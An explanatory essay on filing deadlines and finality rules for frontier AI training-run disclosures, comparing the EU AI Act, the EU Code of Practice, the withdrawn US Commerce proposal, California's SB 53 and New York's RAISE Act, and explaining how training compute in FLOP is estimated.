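# Deadlines and finality rules for disclosing frontier AI training runs

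## What a training-run disclosure is and what makes one final

A training-run disclosure is a report in which an AI developer tells a regulator about a very large computation that it has carried out, or is about to carry out, to build an AI model. The European Union requires such reports, and the United States government proposed in 2024 to require them too. Like tax returns, these disclosures have a filing deadline. Tax returns commonly have a second date as well, after which the taxpayer and the tax office lose most of their power to reopen the figures. No AI law appears to set such a date for training runs. The effect of setting one would depend on how well developers know their own figures when they file, and on how they would behave if they knew their disclosures would become final.

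### Training runs and compute thresholds

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, describe a model as a large set of numeric values, its parameters, in a particular arrangement, its architecture. A training run is the computation that sets those parameters. A computer exposes the model to data and repeatedly adjusts the parameters so that the model comes to reflect patterns in the data. The run starts with pre-training on an enormous general collection of text, images or other material. It continues through fine-tuning on narrower material and reinforcement learning, which rewards the model's better outputs. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, point out that training takes more computing power than any other part of development. They think outsiders can detect a large run partly because it often needs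 thousands of specialised chips in a data centre that draws a great deal of electricity.

Developers count this work in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single calculation, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers stored in the format computers use for decimals. FLOP measures the total amount of calculation, while a chip's speed is given in FLOP per second. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article from The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology, likens the total to the distance a car has travelled. Heim and Koessler give the example of the NVIDIA A100, a chip that can perform 312 trillion operations a second in a common number format. A week at that rate comes to about 1.9 x 10^20 FLOP. To reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, a developer would need roughly 53,000 of these chips running at full speed for a week, or 5,300 for ten weeks.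 Chips rarely run at full speed, so the real number would be higher.

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a legal duty applies. Regulators use thresholds to identify early the few models that could cause large-scale harm. Models trained with more compute make fewer prediction errors, a pattern researchers call scaling laws, and models that make fewer errors tend to be better at both useful and dangerous tasks. Developers can estimate compute before training starts, when there is no finished model to test. Cutting compute to stay under the threshold generally makes the model weaker and therefore less of a concern. A cloud company that rents out the chips can check the amount used without learning the model's design, and small laboratories never come near the threshold.

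Compute is still a poor measure of danger. Heim and Koessler call it a crude proxy for capability and a cruder one for risk, and better algorithms keep reducing the compute that a given ability requires. According to research cited in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, those improvements have the same effect as doubling the training budget about every nine months. Both works conclude that a threshold should serve as a filter to select models for closer examination. This matters for finality because a developer that reports a total below the threshold may face no evaluation or further questions, and a closing date could make that permanent.

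### Three dates

Every filing rule needs an event that starts the clock and a filing deadline, by which the report must reach the regulator. A rule with finality also has a closing date, after which only some people, or none, can reopen the report. Under the EU's AI Act, the clock starts when a model meets the threshold or when "it becomes known that it will be met", and the developer then has two weeks to file. The European Commission's *Article 52* page, which carries the consolidated text of July 2026, contains no closing date.

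A developer's report is a forecast if the deadline is counted from a plan to train, and a measurement if it is counted from the end of the run. The EU rule can produce either. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) ask developers to estimate total compute before the large pre-training run begins, because they will already have had to allocate the chips. A developer whose estimate falls below the threshold should keep monitoring the compute it actually uses. The US Commerce Department's proposed rule, published in the Federal Register (2024), instead called for quarterly reports on what a company had done that quarter and what it planned for the following six months.

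The filing deadline limits what a developer can know when it signs the report, and anyone looking for mistakes has until the closing date to find them. The interval between the end of the run and the closing date deserves more attention than either date alone. Suppose a run starts on the day its report is filed and takes eight months, and the report closes one year after filing. The regulator then has four months to check the final total.

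A closing date also has no effect unless there is a report to finalize. If only developers above the threshold have to file, a missing report might mean a small run, an oversight or concealment. A negative return is a signed statement that the developer has no training run above the threshold. The American proposal came close to requiring one. A company that had filed once and then fell outside the requirements would have had to keep filing until it had affirmed in seven quarterly reports that it had no additions, updates or changes. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, also lists quarterly affirmations from companies with nothing to report, and records the rule as a proposal without legal force. President Trump later revoked the executive order behind the proposal.

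### What the parties can dispute

The most obvious dispute is over the amount of compute used. Heim and Koessler play down the details of measurement because compute in the largest runs grows about fourfold a year, so small differences in method soon stop mattering. That is a fair argument about where to set a threshold, but it is much weaker for a single report near the threshold, where a modest difference in method decides whether the developer has any duties. It is weaker still if that result is permanent.

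There is no agreed standard for which compute to count, so a developer and a regulator may agree on every measurement and still differ on the total. EU law counts cumulative compute, including fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data (training material produced by a model). If a developer generates 100 private samples and trains on the best ten, the European Commission wants the compute for all 100 included. It excludes compute for safety tests and for failed experiments whose results the developer discards. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training. They argue that the evidence for scaling laws concerns pre-training, and that fine-tuning usually adds only about 1 percent. That figure dates from 2024 and would be different for a developer that now uses far more compute for reinforcement learning. California's vetoed Senate Bill 1047 would have treated a covered model as a new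 one if its fine-tuning used more than 3 x 10^25 operations. Two developers could therefore carry out identical runs and truthfully report different totals under different laws. The rules may also change after a developer files, since the Commission warns that it may revise its list of exclusions as the technology changes.

When a deadline runs from the date the developer knew it would cross the threshold, the evidence for that date is in budgets, chip reservations and internal messages rather than in the logs of the run. A developer that decides halfway through a run to double its training data may know that day that it will cross the threshold, weeks before it does.

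The last dispute concerns runs that the developer left out. An accurate report of one run gives no information about another, and closing the report need not settle whether the other run existed. A negative return covers more, because it is a claim about all the developer's training. Even an honest developer may misjudge where a run begins and ends. The Commission treats the large pre-training run and everything the developer later does to the model as the history of a single model, and if a developer merges the parameters of two models, the compute used for both counts toward the total. Two runs that an engineering team considers separate and below the threshold may therefore count as one model that exceeds it.

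### Facts, consequences and four designs

The amount of compute a training run used, such as 6 x 10^24 FLOP, is a fact, while whether the model falls outside the rules is a legal consequence of that fact. A legislature can make either one final without the other. EU law already separates them. A total above 10^25 FLOP creates a presumption that the model poses what the Act calls systemic risk, and the developer may try to rebut it. The Commission may also designate a model on broader criteria even if its compute never reached the threshold.

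If a legislature made only the compute total final, argument about the total would end, but the regulator could still bring the model under the rules because of its capabilities. If it made only the model's status final, the developer would keep its exemption, and the regulator would still get the correct total for its statistics. Developers would presumably prefer the second arrangement, since the status is what costs them money. If a run goes over its forecast, a final report that says "the run used 6 x 10^24 FLOP" preserves a false statement, while one that says "we expected 6 x 10^24 FLOP" may still be true. A total that was right on the closing date may also become out of date if the developer keeps training the model.

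The four designs below differ in whom they bind. Third parties here include courts, other public agencies, competitors and people who claim a model has injured them.

| Design | Developer | Regulator | Third parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revisable filing | May correct the report at any time | May question it at any time | Free to dispute it |
| One-sided finality | Cannot change the report | May still challenge it | Free to dispute it |
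| Finality with a fraud exception | Cannot change the report | Cannot challenge it, unless the developer made it deliberately false or incomplete | Free to dispute it, unless the law extends the rule to them |
| Conclusive certificate | Cannot dispute the certified fact | Cannot dispute the certified fact | Cannot dispute the certified fact, even in court |

One-sided finality prevents a developer from rewriting its report after seeing what an investigation has found, but it also prevents an honest developer from correcting a wrong number. Under a fraud exception, an error of any size stands unless it was deliberate, so the parties argue about what somebody at the company knew rather than how many operations the chips performed. The other three designs concern the developer's own report, but a conclusive certificate is issued by a public authority, and the law treats it as settling the fact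 even if contrary evidence appears later. It can therefore bind people who had no part in the filing.

The EU procedure has no equivalent certificate. The Commission can formally accept a developer's argument that its model poses no systemic risk, but the developer must notify it again if the facts change substantially or if the decision turns out to have relied on incomplete, incorrect or misleading information. The Commission may then reverse its decision, so even a formal acceptance is revisable in the table's terms.

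### The case for closing a report, and the case against

Finality lets a developer plan. A developer whose model is above the EU threshold must evaluate the model, report serious incidents and secure the model against attack, and it has to hire and budget for that work. If a regulator can change the model's status at any time, the developer must either spend money on duties it may not have or risk a penalty for neglecting them. A closing date also pushes the regulator to check a report before companies delete logs and engineers change jobs. Finality also limits repeated disputes, which are themselves a burden. The law firm Walker Morris explains that under the courts' principle of *res judicata*, litigation should come to an end and a defendant should not have to face it repeatedly over the same circumstances.

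The objection is that closing a report does not make it accurate, so honest mistakes and lies both become the official record. The consequences also depend heavily on the direction of the error. A developer whose model is wrongly classified as above the threshold pays for evaluations it did not need. If a model is wrongly classified as below, perhaps nobody outside the company ever tests it, even though the threshold exists to find such models. A closing date also penalises the regulator for being slow, even though the developer holds nearly all the records.

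English judges have weighed the same considerations for court judgments. In *Takhar v Gracefield Developments*, a woman who claimed that her cousin had defrauded her over properties lost her case, then sued to have the judgment set aside for fraud. Civil Litigation Brief's *A second action to set aside an earlier judgment obtained by fraud* (2019) quotes the Supreme Court on the two conflicting principles, "fraud unravels all" and "there must come an end to litigation". The court favoured the first. UKSC Blog's *New Judgment* (2019) reports that the justices held unanimously that a person in her position need not show that she could not have found the evidence with reasonable diligence before the first trial. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, they could not agree on a "bright-line boundary" between the cases where each principle prevails. The analogy with a training-run report is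 loose, because a court hears both sides before giving judgment, whereas a report may not have been tested at all. If anything, this gives the report a weaker claim to finality. The ruling is more useful for drafting a fraud exception, where a legislature must decide whether a regulator may still rely on the exception if it could have caught the lie with an earlier audit.

### A running example

Suppose a rule sets a threshold of 10^25 FLOP and requires negative returns. A developer estimates that a planned training run will use 8.0 x 10^24 FLOP and files a negative return with that figure. The run ends at 1.1 x 10^25 FLOP, which is 10 percent above the threshold and 37.5 percent above the estimate. The Commission's guidelines allow a 30 percent margin of error. These facts don't establish whether the developer was unlucky, careless or dishonest. The regulator learns the final total 14 months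 after the filing, and by then the closing date has passed under any design that has one.

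## What current and proposed filing rules require

The EU AI Act would not have required the developer in the running example to file anything when it estimated its run at 8.0 x 10^24 FLOP, because a company that expects to stay below 10^25 FLOP does not have to report its estimate. Its duty to file would have begun when it learned that the run would exceed that threshold, and it would have had two weeks to do so. The United States has no federal rule of this kind in force, but California and New York have passed laws that mainly require developers to provide documents about the models they release and to report accidents.

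### Notifying the European Commission

Article 52 of the AI Act applies to general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. The company that develops such a model and puts it on the EU market must give notice "without delay", and within two weeks at the latest.

It can be hard to determine when a developer knows that its model will meet the threshold. In its 2025 guidelines, the European Commission expects a developer to notify before training ends if it can reasonably foresee that the model is reasonably likely to reach the threshold. For example, a developer planning a run of 9.5 x 10^24 FLOP may already have to notify if its last three runs all used more compute than planned. The guidelines do not specify what probability counts as "reasonably likely".

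The estimate that a developer makes before pre-training covers all stages of the model's training. If the estimate meets the threshold, the developer may have to notify the Commission before training begins. If it falls short, the developer must keep monitoring compute for the rest of the model's life, so the notification period can begin long after pre-training. For example, a company might release a model at 8 x 10^24 FLOP and cross the threshold a year later with a new round of reinforcement learning.

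In a short notification, the developer gives its compute figure to two significant figures, such as 2.3 x 10^25 FLOP, and describes how it made the estimate and where it had to approximate. It must also document its assumptions and uncertainties. In any later dispute, that record would be the best evidence of whether a wrong estimate was reasonable when the developer made it. Developers send these documents through the online platform EU SEND, which, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, protects their confidentiality, integrity and authenticity.

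Neither Article 52 nor the guidelines' passage on notification expressly requires a developer to correct the compute figure after notifying the Commission. If a company reports a planned 2.3 x 10^25 FLOP and the run ends at 4.0 x 10^25, the model's status does not change, because both figures are above the threshold, and the Commission may be left with the old number. The correct number should be in the model's technical documentation, which covers the compute used in training. The Act requires developers to keep this documentation up to date and to show it to the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body, only on request.

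Developers that were already training or planning a model above the threshold on 2 August 2025 were expected to notify the Commission within two weeks of that date. Companies that had released a model before then have until 2 August 2027 to comply with the Act's duties for that model.

### Arguing that a model is an exception

A developer above the threshold may argue that its model poses no systemic risk. It must submit this argument with its notification, often before the model exists, so the guidelines allow forecast benchmark results as well as actual ones. The guidelines also strongly recommend that the developer describe the model's architecture, size, training data and the tools it is expected to use.

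The developer must prove that the model falls short of the most advanced models, using arguments that "manifestly" call the presumption into question. This becomes harder the further the model's compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. Safety measures do not help the developer's case, because the Commission considers that a dangerous model's risks still need managing even when it has good safeguards.

Before rejecting an argument, the Commission must send the developer a draft decision, hear its response and give it access to the file. Article 52 sets no deadline for the decision, and the developer's duties apply in the meantime. If a model crosses the threshold on 1 March and the Commission accepts the argument on 10 June, the developer has the full set of duties from March to June and is free of them afterwards. If the Commission rejects the argument, the duties continue.

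Acceptance by the Commission is the closest the EU comes to giving a developer a final answer, but paragraph 42 of the guidelines limits that finality. The developer must notify the Commission again if the facts have changed substantially or are expected to. It must report errors only if the decision rested on "substantially incomplete, incorrect or misleading information". In either case, the developer must provide all the relevant information, and the Commission may reverse its decision.

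Paragraph 42 contains no time limit and does not require proof of intent. An engineer's honest mistake in adding up chip-hours could therefore undo an exemption years later, though the word "substantially" presumably protects the developer if the mistake was trivial. Even if the file is accurate and unchanged, the Commission may still bring the model under the rules through a separate power to designate it.

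The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission intends to write the renotification duty into each acceptance decision, which would give the duty a firmer basis than the guidelines alone.

### Designation and the six-month wait

The Commission can designate a model on either of two grounds. The first is that the developer should have notified the Commission and did not. The developer's duties then date back to when the model met the threshold, and the Commission may fine it for failing to notify. Concealing a model is therefore a poor way to gain time, at least if the Commission eventually finds out.

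The second ground covers a model whose capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models, whatever its compute. The Commission judges this by criteria in an annex to the Act, including the model's size, training data and number of users. It may act on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel of independent experts. Under this ground, the duties begin only when the Commission informs the developer, which seems fair because the developer could not have determined the model's status from a compute total.

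A developer designated on the second ground must wait six months before it can ask for a reassessment. Its request must contain "objective, detailed and new reasons that have arisen since the designation decision". If the Commission keeps the designation, the developer must wait another six months before asking again. Article 52, as published by the European Commission, does not give this right to a developer whose arguments against the compute presumption failed.

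The requirement that the reasons be new could make mistakes hard to correct. Suppose the Commission designates a model partly because of a compute figure that the developer overstated, and the developer finds the error three months later. A strict official could say that no new reason has arisen, because the error predates the decision even though its discovery does not. The Commission, however, needs no new reasons to designate a model that it had previously left alone.

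Under Article 263 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, a company normally has two months to ask the EU courts to annul a decision addressed to it. A developer that misses this deadline can no longer challenge the designation directly in court, though it can still ask for reassessment later.

Of the four designs, the EU system is closest to a revisable filing. Paragraph 42 is worded like finality with a fraud exception, but it covers honest errors and changed facts, so very little is final. The designation rules include some one-sided finality, because the developer faces waiting periods and court deadlines that do not bind the Commission.

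Developers also benefit when a model's status can be revised. The Commission expects the standard for "the most advanced models" to rise as capabilities improve, so a model near the frontier when its developer notifies the Commission may be ordinary two years later. If its status were final from the start, the developer would keep paying for evaluations after the model no longer belonged in the category.

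### Limits on investigations and fines

The European Commission's power to fine developers of general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026. *Article 101* sets the maximum fine at 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or EUR 15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of EUR 10 billion could therefore be fined up to EUR 300 million. The Commission must find that the developer acted intentionally or negligently, so a careless report can draw as large a fine as a dishonest one. The Commission can also fine developers for giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to its formal requests for information.

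Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates the first of those requests to 29 August 2026. One set concerned safety, security and outside evaluation, and the other went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. According to Mondaq, neither set was about compute totals. Each request must state a deadline for the reply and warn of the fines for false information.

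The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the detailed procedure. It entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The Commission may demand access to a model's source code, its parameters and the computers that host it, up to the level that the developer's own employees have. The regulation's list of examples of what it can access does not mention the logs of the training run, which an official would need to check a compute figure. However, the list is not exhaustive, and the Commission can separately request documents.

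If the Commission opens proceedings and finds no grounds for a fine, it closes them with a formal decision. It may reopen them if that decision rested on incomplete, incorrect or misleading information, or if the model's systemic risks change significantly. These are examples, so other grounds are possible. PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* (2026) reported that the March 2026 draft would have let the Commission reopen proceedings "at any time". The adopted text omits those words but does not replace them with a deadline.

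Some deadlines bind the developer during proceedings. After the Commission sends its preliminary findings, it must give the developer at least 21 days to respond in writing, and it need not consider anything that arrives late. If a developer finds an exculpatory log on day 25 of a 21-day period, the Commission can choose whether to consider it.

The regulation also introduces limitation periods for fines, which are the closest thing in EU AI law to a deadline for the regulator. In the draft that PPC Land described, the Commission would have five years to impose a fine, starting from the infringement or, if the infringement continued, from when it stopped. Requests for documents and some other investigative steps would restart the five years, but the power to fine would expire after ten years at the latest, not counting time spent in court. The final limitation periods may differ, since the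 Commission changed at least one other period before adoption, raising the minimum time for a written response from 14 days to 21.

After a limitation period of this kind ends, the Commission can no longer fine the developer for the original error, but it could still correct the model's status. A closing date would prevent that correction too. The start of the limitation period is also open to dispute. A false statement in a notification happens on one day, whereas a failure to notify arguably continues until the developer files one. If so, a company that filed a wrong number would be safe from a fine sooner than a company that filed nothing.

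### What the Code of Practice adds

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) is voluntary, and developers can follow it to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, most developers of the most advanced models have signed it. PPC Land reports that companies including Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic committed to it and that Meta declined.

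A signatory to the Code must finalise a safety framework, which describes how it assesses and controls serious risks, within four weeks of notifying the Commission under Article 52 and at least two weeks before releasing the model. The AI Office must receive the framework within five business days of its completion. By the day of release, the signatory must also submit a Model Report that covers the model's risks and explains why it considers them acceptable. It may take up to 15 more business days if it is acting in good faith and supplies an interim report.

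These documents are meant to be updated. The developer reviews its framework at least once a year, and must update the Model Report if it has reason to think its case for releasing the model no longer holds. It generally updates the Model Reports for its most capable models at least every six months. The AI Office must receive each update within five business days.

Serious incidents have shorter deadlines. A first report is due within two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten days for a death, and 15 days for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. While the incident is unresolved, the developer updates its report at least every four weeks. A final report follows within 60 days of resolution. It is the last report in the series, but the Code does not prevent the AI Office from asking about the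 incident again.

This is a workable way to separate what a developer knows early from what it learns later. A legislator could adapt it to compute reporting by requiring an estimate before the run, updates during it and a total soon after it ends. The Code does not set out such a sequence for reporting FLOP.

Companies that have not signed the Code must report to the AI Office how they comply by other means. According to the guidelines, they may also receive more requests for information than signatories. A smaller benefit of signing is that the Commission may treat commitments a company has carried out as a reason to reduce a fine.

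### Whether the EU rules changed in 2026

The European Commission's download page dates its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) to 18 July 2025. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) dates them to 28 April 2026 in one passage and 18 July 2026 in another, which could suggest that the Commission replaced them this year. However, the substance it describes, including the test of 10^23 FLOP for a general-purpose model, matches the 2025 text. The law firm most likely got the year wrong or was looking at a republication.

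The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the AI Act that took effect in July 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems but does not seem to have changed Article 52. The Commission's consolidated text labels the passages that the Omnibus changed, and Article 52 has no such label.

The 10^25 FLOP threshold faces more pressure to change. In February 2026 an internal Commission note listed a review of it among the year's priorities, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). In April, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that experts and EU governments wanted an update but the Commission had not committed to one. Bertuzzi expected tens of models to pass the threshold in the following months. Mayer Brown's summary of the July amendments mentions no change to it.

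The Commission can change the threshold through a delegated act, a type of secondary legislation, without reopening the AI Act, so a closing date would have to allow for later changes. If the closing date makes only the compute total final, officials can compare that total with whatever threshold applies later. But if it makes the model's status final, the law must specify whether a model exempt under an old threshold stays exempt under a new one.

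### The American federal proposal

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, required the Commerce Department to collect information from companies developing or planning to develop the most powerful models. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government survey industry for national defence. Until the department settled on a technical definition, the order applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU threshold. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report.

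The Commerce Department published its proposed rule in September 2024, after a pilot survey. A company would have had to notify the department if it was carrying out a training run of more than 10^26 operations or planned one within six months. The same would have applied to acquiring a computing cluster capable of more than 10^20 operations a second, if the cluster's internal network was fast enough. Notices would have been due on 15 April, 15 July, 15 October and 15 January.

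After receiving a notice, Commerce would have sent the company questions about its training activities, its cybersecurity, who owned and held the model's parameters, and how the model had performed when testers tried to make it misbehave. The company would have had 30 days to answer, and about a week to answer any follow-up questions.

Because the reports were due every three months and covered the next six months, most runs would have appeared more than once. A run planned for September would be in the April notice, which covered activity to mid-October, and again in the July notice. By October the company would be reporting a run it had already done. If the plan grew from 1.2 x 10^26 operations to 2.0 x 10^26 over the summer, the later report would show the increase without anyone having to treat the April notice as misleading.

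This repetition makes a closing date easier to design than in the EU. A legislator could leave the forecasts open and close only the first report after the run ends. The proposal had no such rule. Its version of a negative return, the seven quarters of affirmations, also applied only to companies that had previously reported something, so a company that hid its first large run would not have signed any statement that could later prove false.

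The Defense Production Act allows a fine of up to $10,000 and up to a year in prison for wilful violations. A more general federal law makes it a crime to knowingly make false statements to the government, punishable by up to five years in prison. The $10,000 fine is tiny compared with the EU's fines, but an executive may well fear prison more than a fine the company pays.

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, before Commerce had finalized its rule. A later administration could try again under the Defense Production Act, which did not depend on the order, but for now no American developer has to send the federal government quarterly reports on its training runs.

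### The state laws

California's Senate Bill 53, enacted in September 2025, covers companies based on how much compute they use to train a model. It defines a frontier developer as a company that has trained a model using more than 10^26 operations, or has begun training one with the intention of exceeding that number. Later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count toward the total. Most of the heavier duties apply to large frontier developers, which have annual revenue above $500 million. The law does not require any of these companies to file the compute total or to notify the state when they start a training run.

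Deployment is the main trigger for disclosure. A developer must publish a report on its website about a new frontier model's intended uses and restrictions before or when it releases the model. Large developers must include summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments. They must also publish a safety framework, review it every year, and publish any material change and the reasons for it within 30 days.

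A different duty covers models that stay inside the company. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule of its choosing, a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of frontier models. This is the California law's closest equivalent to the regular reports in the Commerce proposal. But the summary covers risk, so a company could file it accurately for years without disclosing how much compute it had used.

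The last trigger is a critical safety incident, which the developer must report to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must inform an appropriate authority within 24 hours. A developer that learns more later may file an amended report but is not required to, so it could withhold new information that makes it look worse.

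California prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, but it exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. Large developers face a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue. The exemption protects honest and careful developers from punishment even though their reports never become final. If a closing date is meant to spare honest companies a penalty for early mistakes, the exemption achieves much of that and lets the state keep correcting the record.

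New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, follows the California model after amendments agreed with Governor Kathy Hochul. Large developers must publish their safety frameworks and report safety incidents within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred, compared with 15 days in California. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee these developers. The attorney general can sue over missing reports and false statements, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

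Here too, the rules cover developers based on compute, but most of what a developer files depends on releases and incidents. A first report filed within the 72-hour limit is likely to contain errors, since a company may need weeks to understand what went wrong. If the deadline for corrections came soon after filing, the least reliable version would become the final record.

### A proposal to disclose the use of AI in development

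A newer framework from Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, would change what companies disclose by requiring them to tell the federal government how they use AI to develop new models. *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) described the framework in late October 2026. The proposal came as a task force under Jay Clayton was working out the government's relationship with AI developers.

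Compute totals show little about how much of the research AI systems did. Under the EU guidelines, a developer may leave out compute that improves a model only through lessons people learn from it, such as compute used for exploratory research. The guidelines do not cover the case where an AI system runs the experiments and learns the lessons. Two companies could report the same FLOP figure even if people did nearly all the research at one and AI systems did much of it at the other.

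A disclosure of how much research AI did would be harder to make final than a compute figure. Everyone can at least count chip operations, whereas "AI did 40 percent of the research" depends on how the company divides up the work and who rates it. A legislator who wanted to make these reports final could more sensibly do so for particular facts, such as which model had permission to start training runs on a given date.

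The table covers the rules whose filing terms are specific enough to compare. Entries under "closing date" apply to the report itself, and limits on penalties or lawsuits are noted separately.

| Rule | Trigger | Filing deadline | Duty to update | Power to reopen | Penalty for falsehood | Closing date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 52 | Model reaches 10^25 FLOP, or developer knows it will | Two weeks | Renotify if an accepted exemption rests on substantially wrong or outdated facts | Commission may reverse an acceptance or designate the model | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or EUR 15 million, whichever is higher | None; limitation periods apply to fines |
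| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | Notification, release or serious incident | Framework five business days after completion; Model Report by release; incidents 2 to 15 days | Yearly framework review; Model Report generally every six months for the most capable models | AI Office may ask further questions | Fines under the AI Act | None |
| Commerce proposal, 2024 (never in force) | Run above 10^26 operations or large cluster, current or planned within six months | Quarterly | New report each quarter | Commerce could ask follow-up questions | Fine or prison under federal law | None |
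| California SB 53 | Release, internal use or incident | At release; every three months; 15 days, or 24 hours in an emergency | Framework changes within 30 days; amended incident reports optional | Attorney general may sue | Up to $1 million per violation for large developers, with a good-faith defence | None |
| New York RAISE Act (from 2027) | Mainly release or incident | 72 hours for incidents | Framework must stay current | Attorney general may sue | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | None |

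## How accurately training compute can be known at the deadline

Even after a training run ends, the developer can only estimate how much compute it used. *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele et al., 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, explains that chip software and the way a compiler translates the training code can both affect the count. The usual methods therefore give approximations, so a total that the law makes final would still be approximate.

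### Two ways to estimate the total

The hardware-based method starts from the chips:

C = N x L x H x U

C is the training compute in FLOP. N is the number of chips, L is the number of seconds they run, and H is the peak speed of one chip in FLOP per second. U is utilisation, the average share of that peak speed that the chips achieve.

Suppose the developer in the running example plans to use 3,000 NVIDIA H100 chips for 78 days, or about 6.74 million seconds. The European Commission puts the peak speed of an H100 at 989 trillion operations a second. At 40 percent utilisation, the run would use 3,000 x 6.74 million x 9.89 x 10^14 x 0.4 = 8.0 x 10^24 FLOP.

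Utilisation is the hardest of these numbers to predict. Chips are idle much of the time while data arrives from memory or earlier calculations finish. Erben and colleagues give a typical utilisation range of 20 to 60 percent for language models. With the same chips and 78 days, the total would be 4.0 x 10^24 FLOP at 20 percent and 1.2 x 10^25 at 60 percent.

The architecture-based method starts from the model:

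C ≈ 6 x P x D

P is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens (words and pieces of words) in the training data. The formula works for dense transformers, language models of the standard design in which every parameter helps to process every token. Processing a token takes about two operations per parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more, which gives the formula its factor of six. A model with 100 billion parameters and 13.3 trillion training tokens needs 6 x 10^11 x 1.33 x 10^13 FLOP, which is again 8.0 x 10^24.

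Mixture-of-experts models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, so P should include only the active ones. If a model has 600 billion parameters but uses 40 billion per token, a developer that enters the larger number will overstate its compute by a factor of 15. Training on very long texts adds operations that the formula omits, although the effect is usually small. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, the formula gives 3.8 x 10^25 FLOP and a more detailed calculation gives 4.06 x 10^25.

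Before training, the architecture-based method has an advantage because the developer chooses both P and D. A slow cluster makes the run take longer but doesn't change how much data the model has to process. Chip failures occurred about every three hours during the training of Llama 3, but by one estimate they reduced utilisation by only 1 percent. A large overshoot is therefore more likely to come from a change of plan than from hardware problems. The developer in the example would reach 1.1 x 10^25 FLOP if it trained on 18.3 trillion tokens instead of 13.3 trillion.

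### How far the two methods disagree

Erben and colleagues cite earlier research that found the two methods can differ by up to a factor of 2. In their own comparison of 23 estimates for models whose developers had published the necessary details, the methods differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. If one method gives 8.0 x 10^24 FLOP and the other gives a figure 1.4 times higher, the second estimate is 1.1 x 10^25, so a developer could cross the threshold just by changing its method. A company with complete internal logs should be able to estimate its compute more accurately than outsiders working from published figures.

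Part of the gap may come from what each method counts. To save memory, developers often discard intermediate results and calculate them again later. The Commission excludes this repeated work, but a raw count of chip activity includes it. If a developer repeats the whole first stage of processing, the chips perform eight operations per parameter for each token instead of six. A run that the Commission's method puts at 8.0 x 10^24 FLOP would then come to 1.07 x 10^25 in the raw count.

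The number format is another source of error. Chips typically work about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit numbers, so a developer that takes the wrong peak speed from the data sheet will get a compute estimate that is wrong by about a factor of 2.

The study recommends that developers report both estimates and that the regulator use an average. The main text specifies the geometric mean, while the annex specifies the harmonic mean, which is always lower when the estimates differ. For estimates of 8.0 x 10^24 and 1.26 x 10^25, the geometric mean is just above the EU threshold and the harmonic mean is just below it. A regulator would have to settle such details before it could treat any total as final.

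Comparing the two estimates can expose a developer only if it lies by a large margin. The study gives a more than tenfold gap as an example of one implausible enough to be evidence of non-compliance. A developer that underreported its total by 20 percent to stay below the threshold would produce a far smaller gap.

### The 30 percent margin

The Commission lets developers choose how to estimate training compute, provided that in their best judgement the true total is within 30 percent of the figure they report. For the running example's estimate of 8.0 x 10^24 FLOP, the true total could be anywhere from 5.6 x 10^24 to 1.04 x 10^25 FLOP. The developer could therefore honestly report a figure below the threshold for a run that ends above it.

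Every estimate between about 7.7 x 10^24 (the threshold divided by 1.3) and 10^25 is ambiguous, because the true total could be above the threshold and still be within the margin. Estimates from 10^25 up to about 1.43 x 10^25 are ambiguous too, but developers with those estimates have to notify the Commission anyway.

The example run ended at 1.1 x 10^25 FLOP, which is outside the margin. To be within it, the developer would have had to report at least 8.5 x 10^24. The Commission measures the error against the reported figure. If it measured against the true total instead, the developer's estimate would have been 27 percent too low, which is within the margin.

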